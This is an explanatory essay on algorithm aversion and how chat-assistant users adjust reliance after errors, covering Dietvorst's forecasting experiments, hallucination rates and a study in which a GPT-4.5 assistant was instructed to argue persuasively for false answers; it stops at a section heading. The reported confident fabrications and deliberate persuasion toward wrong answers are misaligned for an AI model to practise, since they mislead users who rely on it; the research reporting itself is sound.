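# Algorithm aversion and how users of chat assistants change their reliance after seeing errors

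## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgment over that of a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and argued that people acquire much of it by watching an algorithm make mistakes. Their experiments used statistical models that forecast a number. Hundreds of millions of people now take advice from chat assistants such as ChatGPT, in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) answers open questions in conversation. Chat assistants also make mistakes, but they make them in fluent prose and on any subject, and a user who does not know the subject may never discover them. It is therefore far from obvious that research on forecasting models applies to these users.

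A case from early 2025 shows the difficulty. OpenAI's product page for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, included a sample report about smartphones. In *The Deep Research problem*, the analyst Benedict Evans, who knows that market well, checked a table that gave Apple's iOS 69% of the Japanese market and Android 31%. The table's two sources were Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year, if it ever had. Statista's source was a research firm whose figures were close to the reverse, 63% Android and 36% iOS. A survey by a Japanese regulator also had Android ahead, 53% to 47%.

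Now suppose that Evans asks the same tool for a report on something he has never studied, say Japanese pension law. The text will read just as well as the smartphone report did, but he knows nothing he can check it against. Does the wrong figure for Japan make him more suspicious of the pension report? It might make him check more, make him give up on the tool, or have no effect. Many users start from the same position. Those interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they spotted ChatGPT's mistakes mainly on subjects they already knew.

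### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. They illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic, arrives twenty minutes late, and learns that the traffic was not that bad. Most people would shrug off this mistake if it were their own, but if a satellite navigation device had made it, many would lose confidence in the device and hesitate to use it again in a similar situation.

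The term has since been used more loosely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, when its subject is what people do after seeing an algorithm err. The distinction matters for chat assistants because someone can be happy with a tool on the first day and avoid it after its first mistake. The narrower sense, aversion that follows visible errors, is the one relevant to Evans and his pension report.

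Logg and colleagues gave the name algorithm appreciation to a tendency in the other direction: giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm and not from a person. They measure the weight directly. A participant makes an estimate, receives a piece of advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 140 pounds, is then told 160 and settles on 150, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. The weight is 0% if they ignore the advice and 100% if they adopt it outright. Algorithm appreciation means that people move further toward 160 when they believe an algorithm produced it.

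The experiments behind algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation made different comparisons, so the two should not be treated as ends of one scale. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had participants choose between a model's forecasts and their own. Logg and colleagues object that a person who picks their own forecast may distrust the model or may simply be overconfident, and that only a comparison with another human adviser can separate the two explanations. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, argue more broadly that the field lacks a shared understanding of what the two terms mean and how to measure them. One person can show appreciation before any experience of a system and aversion after watching it fail.

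### Trust and reliance

Studies of this subject sometimes measure what people say about a system and sometimes what they do with it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated systems, states the difference as "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

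People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. An employee with an hour to summarise three hundred pages may use the office chat assistant despite thinking poorly of it. Answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence about reliance, and a user who trusts an assistant less after an error may go on using it as before.

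With a forecasting model, reliance means accepting the forecast or moving towards it. With a chat assistant, it covers whether users follow, check or ignore an answer, and whether they stop asking. Some of this is visible in the conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of real chat logs, sorts the user's next message into accepting the answer, checking it (asking for a source, say) and challenging it (disputing it or proposing a correction). Biswas and Lin also warn that such logs record what users type next but very little about what they privately believe or later decide. The logs would not show, for example, that a user read an answer and then phoned a lawyer.

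Users can rely on a system too much, by following wrong advice (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting right advice (underreliance). The older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, resulting from a mismatch between what users expect of a system and what it can do. Raees and Papangelis note that if a system is right nearly all the time, a person who accepts everything it produces will do well without having shown any ability to tell good advice from bad, and will accept the first serious error too.

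Recalibration is a change in reliance, after experience, towards the level that the system's real accuracy warrants. A user who drops an assistant that was better than anything else available has not recalibrated, because their reliance has moved away from that level. Relying more on a system after a run of correct answers may be recalibration just as much as growing wary after an error. Most recalibration needs outcome feedback, which means being told, or finding out, whether an answer was correct. Evans got this feedback by spending time in the sources.

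### From an error to a change in reliance

For an error to change what a user does, the user has to notice it, judge how much it matters, decide whether it bears on other topics, and act on those judgments. The effect can stop at any of these steps, so a study of only one step can easily mislead about the whole process.

Users must notice an error before they can count it against the assistant. If they take it for a correct answer, it may even count in the assistant's favour. The detection rate is the share of an assistant's errors that the user recognises as errors. Evans noticed the error in the Japanese figure because he knew the market and went looking. A reader without that knowledge would probably have copied the table into a slide.

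Next the user has to decide how much the error should change their view of the assistant. One wrong market share figure might be a slip in an otherwise sound report, or a sign that the assistant does not read its sources. The error weight is the number of ordinary errors that one noticed error counts for in the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy. With an error weight of 1, the user counts the noticed error as a single ordinary error. Algorithm aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues use the term, implies that users give a machine's mistake a higher weight than a person's.

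Some rough arithmetic shows how noticing and weighing interact. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *w* the error weight, and assume that the user never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. Then

error rate the user believes in = *e* × *d* × *w*.

If 20 in 100 answers are wrong and the user catches a quarter of the wrong ones, the user sees 5 errors. Counting each error once gives an estimated error rate of 5%, which leads the user to rely on the assistant too much, while counting each four times gives the correct rate of 20%. In general, the user's belief is accurate only when *d* × *w* = 1, where *d* is the share of errors the user catches and *w* is the weight given to each. In an experiment where participants see every error, any weight above 1 is excessive, but the same weight could be about right for someone who sees one error in four. A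 heavy penalty for visible errors, which looks irrational in the laboratory, might therefore partly make up for the errors a chat user misses.

That would only fix the overall figure, though. An assistant may be reliable on cookery and poor on tax law, and a user can be right about its average reliability but badly wrong about both topics. Extending a judgement to other topics is therefore a separate step. Carry-over is the effect that experience with a system in one topic or task has on reliance in another. Whether it is a mistake depends on the cause of the error, which users can rarely identify. If the Japanese figure was wrong because the tool misreads its sources, the pension report will have the same fault and Evans should be wary of it. If the cause was peculiar to smartphone statistics, his wariness would be misplaced.

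The last step is acting, and a lower opinion of an assistant can lead to different actions. Evans says a table saves him no time if he has to check every number. But he thinks the tool could cut a couple of days' work to a couple of hours when someone wants a long report on a subject he knows deeply, because he can fix the mistakes himself. He has little confidence in the output but would still use it where he can catch its errors.

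### Four predictions

Applied to chat assistants, the literature on algorithm aversion suggests four predictions.

1. Seeing errors lowers reliance, even on a system that is better than the alternative.
2. The loss is greater than it would be for a person who made the same errors.
3. The loss covers the whole system and not only the topic of the error.
4. The loss lasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues explicitly propose that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after the same mistake, and that people may abandon the algorithm even after watching it beat the human. They don't claim that this effect spreads to other topics or that it lasts. Readers often infer both, understandably, because "abandoning" a tool sounds like giving it up completely and permanently. But the participants made their choice right after the practice forecasts, and it concerned more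 forecasts of the same kind. Even the driver in the navigation example only hesitates to use the device in a similar situation.

Everyday intuitions conflict on whether the loss spreads from one topic to others. In a speech about the news media, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a reader who finds an article on a familiar subject full of errors, then turns the page and believes the report on foreign affairs. He called this the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and contrasted it with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything), which he thought better described how we treat people who lie to us. Jim Nielsen applies the idea to chatbots in his blog post *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*. He writes that users are exasperated by the errors in one answer, then open a new chat with their faith restored.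 Evans reacted in the opposite way. He wrote that once he had found one mistake in the table, he could not trust it, however many more there were, and he thought the same problem would apply to ten pages of text. None of this is evidence about users in general, and Crichton told his audience that he would offer no factual support for anything he said.

Lee and See give more exact terms for breadth and duration. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of a system's separate functions rather than the system as a whole. A loss of reliance across every topic would show low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Duration matters more for chat assistants than for a fixed statistical model because companies keep replacing the underlying language model, so a user who stays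 away because of last year's errors may be judging a model that is no longer in use.

### Two different settings

The predictions come from experiments with a particular kind of algorithm, and a chat assistant differs from it in at least four respects.

| | Forecasting algorithm in the experiments | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A number | Prose |
| Scope | One task | Any topic |
| Truth | Shown after every practice trial | Rarely shown |
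| Alternative | A human forecaster (the participant or another, anonymous participant) | Often none ready to hand |

The form of the output affects both whether users notice an error and how much weight they give it. A numerical forecast misses by a definite amount, whereas a prose answer can be right in its main point, wrong about a date and misleading in its emphasis. A prose answer also includes arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observe that open conversation could improve people's judgment of an adviser by giving them more to judge, or could damage it through rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. Earlier studies used numerical estimates and binary cues, so they could not determine which effect occurs.

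Open-ended questions also make it less clear whether the user or the system is to blame for an error. Participants in the forecasting experiments did not write the model's instructions, so the errors were clearly the model's. A chat user who gets a bad answer may wonder whether a better question would have produced a better answer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists this doubt among the reasons it is unclear how far research on conventional algorithms applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images.

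The definition of algorithm aversion requires a human whose judgment the person could choose instead, so it is hard to apply when no human is readily available. Someone with a question about pension law at eleven at night can ask the assistant, search the web, or go without an answer. If an earlier error has made them wary of the assistant, they may do an extra search or never ask the question. An experiment that offers a choice between model and human would not detect either response.

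Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that their effect might depend on features their forecasting tasks shared, and they expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. As stated, the original theory predicts only that users who notice a chat assistant's errors will turn against it.

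## The original experiments on seeing an algorithm err

Long before 2015, researchers knew that people often reject forecasting formulas that outperform them. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies put their average advantage at about 10%. Dietvorst and colleagues list earlier explanations for why people still preferred human forecasts, including a desire for perfect forecasts and a feeling that algorithms are dehumanising, but remark that most rested on anecdote. They proposed that watching an algorithm make mistakes puts people off. An experiment could test this, because people who had not watched the algorithm should then be more willing to use it.

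### The tasks and the choice

In Study 1, participants in a laboratory at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw the files of real past applicants, which included undergraduate degree, admissions test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each person's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. The researchers told participants that the admissions office also had a statistical model that used the same information, and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it from the records of hundreds of past students.

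The experiment began with a practice stage that differed between four randomly assigned groups. The model group saw the model's forecast and the true percentile for each of 15 applicants. The human group made their own forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the true percentile after each one. A third group did both, so they could compare their own forecast with the model's and the true percentile each time. The control group had no practice.

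All participants then learned that they would make forecasts for ten more applicants and earn $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They could not switch halfway or combine the two. Those who chose the model still made their own forecasts, so the researchers could calculate what each person would have earned with either choice.

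The other four studies varied this procedure.

| Study | Participants | Task | Practice forecasts | Paid forecasts | Alternative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | MBA applicants | 15 | 10 | Own forecasts |
| 2 | 206, laboratory | MBA applicants | 15 | 10 | Own forecasts |
| 3a | 410, online | Airline passengers | 10 | 1 | Own forecasts |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Airline passengers | 10 | 1 | Own forecasts |
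| 4 | 354, laboratory | MBA applicants | 15 | 10 | Another participant's forecasts |

In Study 2, everyone saw both the model and themselves perform during practice, and only the payment rule differed between groups. In the airline task, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many passengers flew out of them in 2011. They worked from five facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports. A perfect answer earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with a larger sample. In Study 4, each participant was paired with someone from Study 1, saw exactly what that person had seen during practice, and bet on either the model or that person.

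The model did better than the humans in all five studies. On the MBA task, its forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the outcomes, against .16 for the participants' forecasts (1 means that forecasts and outcomes rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated). On the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the participants. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% larger on the airline task.

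The MBA model was more accurate than the participants but still not very good. In Study 1's practice stage, it missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by about 27. Judging by the average bonuses, which were $1.78 for the model and $1.38 for the participants out of a possible $10, the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. Someone who watched 15 of the model's forecasts would typically have seen around 12 miss by more than five percentiles.

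### What participants chose

Dietvorst and colleagues show the choices in a chart. The counts come from two teaching texts that rerun the analysis on the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b. The percentages below are the share of each group that bet on the model.

| Seen in practice | Study 1 | Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
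| Own forecasts only | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Model's forecasts only | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

In Study 1, 64% of participants who had not seen the model make forecasts chose to bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. In Study 3b, the shares were 57% and 43%. Practising their own forecasts had no detectable effect on participants' choices in either study, even though those who practised saw themselves make bigger mistakes than the model's.

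Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them (610 of 741) had seen it beat the human on average error during practice. That share varied considerably by task. The sample sizes behind the significance tests imply that the model won for 61 of 90 people in Study 1 and for 92 of 99 in Study 3a. In Study 1, the MBA task, a fair number of participants had therefore just watched themselves do better than the model over 15 forecasts, so it was reasonable for them to bet on themselves. Even without those people, the Study 1 participants who saw both were much less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it.

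Study 2 suggests that people's confidence in their own forecasts also affected the choice. One group earned money for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. They chose the model less often than the other groups did. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else, but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67), apparently because the target was easier.

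Study 4 tested whether the effect occurs only because people protect their own judgment. Participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it. In every condition, however, participants were more willing to bet on the model than those in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing results between experiments, but suggest that aversion may be stronger when the algorithm would replace people's own forecasts.

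"Aversion" may be too strong a word for some of these results. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that someone can consistently prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food. In Study 3b, more than two in five of the people who had watched the model make mistakes still bet on it. The experiments show a shift in preference that was large in Study 1 and moderate in Study 3b.

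### Confidence and beliefs

After the choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. It was lowest, at 2.5, among those who had seen only the model. The fall in confidence in the model was statistically significant in all four studies that varied whether people saw it perform. Confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4.

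Study 4, the exception, was the only study in which the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. Participants who saw neither forecaster rated their confidence in this stranger at 3.11, and those who saw only the stranger's forecasts rated it at 2.79. Confidence in the model still fell further, from about 3.3 to about 2.9. But part of the leniency towards humans in the other studies may have been participants' leniency towards themselves.

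The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. They used it to test whether seeing the model perform changed the choice by lowering confidence in the model or by raising confidence in the human. In all four studies, confidence in the model accounted for a significant part of the effect, and confidence in the human did not. This fits the theory well, but every confidence rating came after the choice, and in Study 1 after the ten paid forecasts as well. People who have just chosen the human over the model have a reason to say they think little of the model, so some of the low confidence could be a result of the choice rather than its cause.

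Lower confidence in the model doesn't fully explain these choices either. Participants who had seen the model perform ended up about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most bet on the human instead of splitting roughly evenly. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people with equal confidence in the two, a majority chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. It seems that people would use the model only if they were clearly more confident in it than in the human, and that seeing its errors was enough to remove that difference.

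Participants who had watched only the model estimated its accuracy more realistically than the control group did, but they still overestimated it. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, and those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%. The pattern was the same in the airline task in Study 3b, where the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and those who had watched only the model expected 15. The model ranked 6 perfectly.

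These figures give a rough estimate of the error weight if we count any forecast more than five percentiles off as an error. The model erred 82% of the time, and people who had watched only the model believed it erred 72% of the time. Since they saw every error, the implied weight is 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.9. People who had practised only their own forecasts believed they erred 73% of the time, when the true rate was about 86%, which gives a weight of about 0.85. The calculation ignores people's prior expectations, which probably lowered both weights. Still, it gives no sign that participants exaggerated the model's error rate or counted its errors much more heavily than their own, and their opinion of the model fell further largely because it started higher.

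Participants also lowered their estimates of their own performance, a change that is easy to miss in their confidence ratings and choices. Practice alone cut their estimates of their own hit rate from 37% to 27% in Study 1, and the number of states they expected to rank perfectly from 17 to 8 in Study 3b. Although they had learned that they were worse than they thought, they bet on themselves about as often as before.

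In Study 1, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated, on average, that the model would hit the target 37% of the time and that they would hit it 32% of the time. They were much too optimistic about both, but their five-point gap was close to the real gap of four. Even so, 77% of them bet on themselves. The averages can hide many individuals who thought they were better than the model, and participants gave these estimates after choosing. Still, the results suggest that people can become better at judging accuracy while relying less on the more accurate forecaster. Choosing the wrong forecaster cost them only about 40 cents on average, and some may have been willing to give that up to rely on themselves.

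### Where the evidence is weaker

Study 3a gave the theory the least support. People who had seen both forecasters perform were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen the model perform (p = .030, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). Among those who had seen the model win, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = .111). This second comparison matters most because the theory's most striking claim is that people abandon an algorithm even after watching it beat the human. The difference was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4.

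Dietvorst and colleagues explain in a footnote that they ran Study 3b because they had seen "some weaker results" in similar studies before Study 3a and wanted to be sure that Study 3a was not a fluke. Study 3b was two and a half times as large and confirmed the effect. The earlier, weaker results also suggest that the effect on this kind of task is modest and that the 40-point drop in Study 1 is a poor guide to its usual size. *Replication report resources*, a teaching guide that uses the 2015 paper as its worked example, puts the effect in Study 3b at about 14 percentage points and notes similar sizes in Study 3a and in the one published replication its author knew of.

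The effect may have been smaller on the airline task because the model's lead was much larger there. Any of several differences in study design could also have contributed. The airline studies used online participants instead of people in a laboratory, ten practice forecasts instead of fifteen, and one paid forecast instead of ten.

These experiments also don't quite establish that people punish an algorithm more than a human for the same mistake, because the model and the human never made the same mistakes. The inference is plausible, since the humans' mistakes were larger and seeing them did not make participants less likely to choose the humans. A direct test would compare a person and a machine that make identical errors, and later experiments of that kind have produced mixed results.

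### What the design holds fixed

Four features recur in these experiments. The alternative to the model is usually the participant's own judgment. Participants must commit to one or the other for all the paid forecasts. Each error has a definite size, and participants see every error in the practice forecasts shown to them. A person using a chat assistant may face none of these conditions, so whether the result applies to chat assistants depends on which conditions it requires.

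The effect survived in Study 4, where the alternative to the model was someone else's forecast rather than the participant's own, but it does need a human alternative of some kind. In all five studies a human forecast was available, and switching to it took no extra effort, since participants had to enter their own forecasts for the paid rounds whichever way they had bet. Rejecting the model therefore had no downside apart from the lost bonus. Chat users often have no such ready substitute, and the experiments cannot show whether the same loss of confidence would make people give up a tool they could not easily replace.

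The effect also doesn't require a choice that covers several forecasts, since it appeared in Studies 3a and 3b, where the choice covered only one. The all-or-nothing format matters more. A participant might ideally give the model 60% of the weight in a combined forecast, then lower this to 45% after seeing it miss. On a sliding scale that is a mild correction, but in these experiments the same person switches from the model to the human and counts as having abandoned the model. Seeing errors would probably lower reliance on any measure, but the forced choice can make a small change of opinion look like a complete rejection. The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, later showed that the format makes a difference. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

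Because the errors had a definite size, the researchers could add them up, show that the model was better, and calculate what each participant lost by mistakenly rejecting it. Without such a measure, researchers could still observe people turning away from a system, but often couldn't tell whether they were wrong to. It is unknown whether the loss of confidence itself depends on errors having a visible size, because no study varied the model's errors while keeping everything else the same. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that people would choose the model if it were sufficiently superior, but they did not find how much better it would have to be.

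The result depends most heavily on participants seeing every error, which was the treatment. Dietvorst and colleagues describe this as seeing the model "perform, and therefore err". Percentile forecasts almost always miss by some amount, and participants saw the true answer beside each one, so anyone who watched the model perform also saw it err. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of learning how good the model is. Separating them would require another group that saw the model perform well.

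Users of chat assistants are often closer to a situation that no group in the five studies faced. Someone who misses most of an assistant's errors sees an occasional failure among what look like many successes.

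## Whether users notice a chat assistant's errors

Participants in the 2015 experiments could not overlook the model's mistakes, but users of a chat assistant mostly have to find its mistakes themselves. If they find few, the assistant's mistakes will cause little algorithm aversion.

### How often current models are wrong

How often chat assistants state falsehoods depends heavily on what people ask. Rates in tests published in 2026 ranged from under 4% to over 50%.

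One narrow measure of error is how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install instead of writing their own. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers from each of five models and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024, so the lowest rate has barely changed. Programmers will usually discover these errors because the installation fails.

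Rates are much higher in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult questions spread over several turns of conversation. On its Python programming questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) of 22.7%, which fell to 11.3% with extended reasoning and web search. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 20.0% without web search and 22.0% with it, and the small model GPT-5-nano had a rate of 56.7%. On research questions and medical guidelines, errors became more common as the conversation went on.

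Health questions have produced some of the worst results. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) describes a test by seven researchers in which about half of the chatbots' answers were wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a *Lancet* study in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the worst accepted more than half. The newspaper also describes a 2024 hoax in which researchers invented an eye disorder called bixonimania and put fake studies of it online. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the disorder as real, although the fake studies stated that they were entirely made up.

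The designers of these tests often chose questions because they were hard, so none of the figures is the error rate for ordinary use. Companies have also released stronger models since. The calculation later in this section uses an error rate of 10% because it is a convenient round number, but the true rate could easily be several times lower for simple questions and several times higher for difficult ones.

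### Why the wording gives little warning

People judge advisers partly by their manner. Someone who doesn't know the answer will often hesitate or suggest asking somebody else. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and the false ones tend to be just as fluent. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, says in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its area.

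Eickhoff gives the example of a person with early-stage cancer who asks a chatbot which alternative clinics can treat it successfully. The answer is polished and has footnotes, but some of its claims are unfounded and the footnotes lead nowhere. Readers who follow the footnotes will quickly discover the problem, but the footnotes give anyone who doesn't check them, if anything, more reason to believe the answer.

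In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" and says their makers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth. The article adds that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries go unnoticed. If developers remove the obvious errors first, users could catch a smaller share of errors as accuracy rises. This is conjecture, but it would mean that better models give users less practice in spotting mistakes.

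Users can protect themselves from errors by checking answers, but many don't. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the US and UK, 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. The figure is only a rough guide, because F-Secure sells security software and has an interest in the subject. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that advised voters, most interviewees knew that such systems have limitations, but few questioned its claims and none could recall a specific falsehood. The chatbot may not have told them any, but they would have had trouble knowing whether it had.

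People who know that AI tools make things up can still miss particular cases. Axios mentions a reporter on AI who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had made up. It also mentions a book about AI and truth in which the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations.

### Five conversations, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a bad assistant when nobody tells them that its answers are wrong. In their first three experiments, psychology students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. The students got about half right, which is no better than guessing.

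Each student then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave the assistant an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. They warned the students that the assistant might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. They covered questions that the student had answered with great confidence, two of them correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant defended the right answer in all four conversations, in two or in none, depending on the student's group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student adopted its answer.

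In Experiment 1, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 was the same but without this feedback. Experiment 3 randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and dropped the assistant that was right half the time. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student was unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. This was a much harder test of the assistant's influence, because adopting the assistant's answer meant giving up a correct answer that the student had been, on average, 95% sure of.

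The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer to the last question, grouped by the assistant's record in the first four conversations.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

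The assistant's record made a large difference with feedback but no detectable difference without it. In Experiment 2, without feedback, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong assistant did slightly better without feedback, though the gap could easily be due to chance (p = .351).

The results with feedback fit the prediction that seeing errors lowers reliance, but they don't show algorithm aversion. Relying less on an assistant that is always wrong is recalibration, because the assistant is worse than the student's own judgment. The students still relied on it too much. In Experiment 1, 61% adopted the answer of an assistant they had seen fail in every previous conversation. They had been unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched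 by chance, but the difference was statistically significant.

Feedback showing that the assistant had been right apparently also made students more vulnerable to its first error. In Experiment 3, two thirds of those who knew it had been right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had used the same assistant without feedback. Raees and Papangelis similarly warned about people who accept everything from a system that is nearly always right.

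Experiment 3 also helps to explain why the assistant was so persuasive. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message presenting one answer as correct. Across all groups, 17% of these students adopted the answer in the message, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The assistant's explanations therefore added a lot to its influence, even though they all supported a false answer on this last question.

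### Resistance that did not turn into distrust

The students could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the assistant had any track record, those who disagreed with it adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. In Experiment 3, the rates differed little in the first conversation, but over the first four conversations without feedback they were 81% and 48%. The one-line messages produced no such gap. Something in the conversations evidently helped students resist false answers, perhaps because a bad argument gives people more to object to than a bare assertion does.

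This resistance depended on how sure the students were. Using all their data, Jones and colleagues estimate that for someone 90% confident in their own answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. For someone 50% confident, the difference was about one point. This is consistent with the reports of the ChatGPT users who said they caught its mistakes mainly on familiar subjects. Oddly, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Few of these undergraduates claimed advanced knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about real experts. Students who enjoy effortful thinking resisted better.

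The students' behaviour on the last question gives no sign that they had concluded the assistant was unreliable, even after resisting several of its false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to blame the assistant. The students had some reason to be unsure, because the questions were misleading by design and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A disagreement was therefore poor evidence of who was mistaken. Evans had much better grounds for confidence when he found a wrong market share in a field he knew professionally, and he drew a conclusion about the whole report. The experiments may therefore understate what people learn from errors in their own fields.

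The students' ratings suggest they were partly aware of the assistant's errors. At the end of Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had said incorrect things. The always-right assistant averaged 3.0, while the half-right and always-wrong assistants both averaged 4.0. The students sensed some difference, but they could not tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. In Experiment 1, which gave feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but their estimates of how often each erred did not differ reliably.

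Jones and colleagues also found that when the assistant defended a false answer, it used mathematics and general principles less often and was more likely to begin by acknowledging the student's point of view. An attentive reader could in principle use these clues, but they are average differences across many conversations, and a user who sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary chat users. The model was used to persuade students, whereas most errors by deployed assistants are accidental and may come with weaker arguments. The researchers told students not to look anything up and paid nothing for correct answers, so students had no way to check and little reason to. The study also covered only five short conversations in one sitting, while over months of use people discover some errors when a recipe fails or a form is returned.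 These conditions probably made errors harder to detect than in normal use. On the other hand, the students had already committed to an answer before the assistant contradicted them, which may have made errors easier to notice than they are for someone who asks about Japanese pension law and usually has no answer of their own to defend.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

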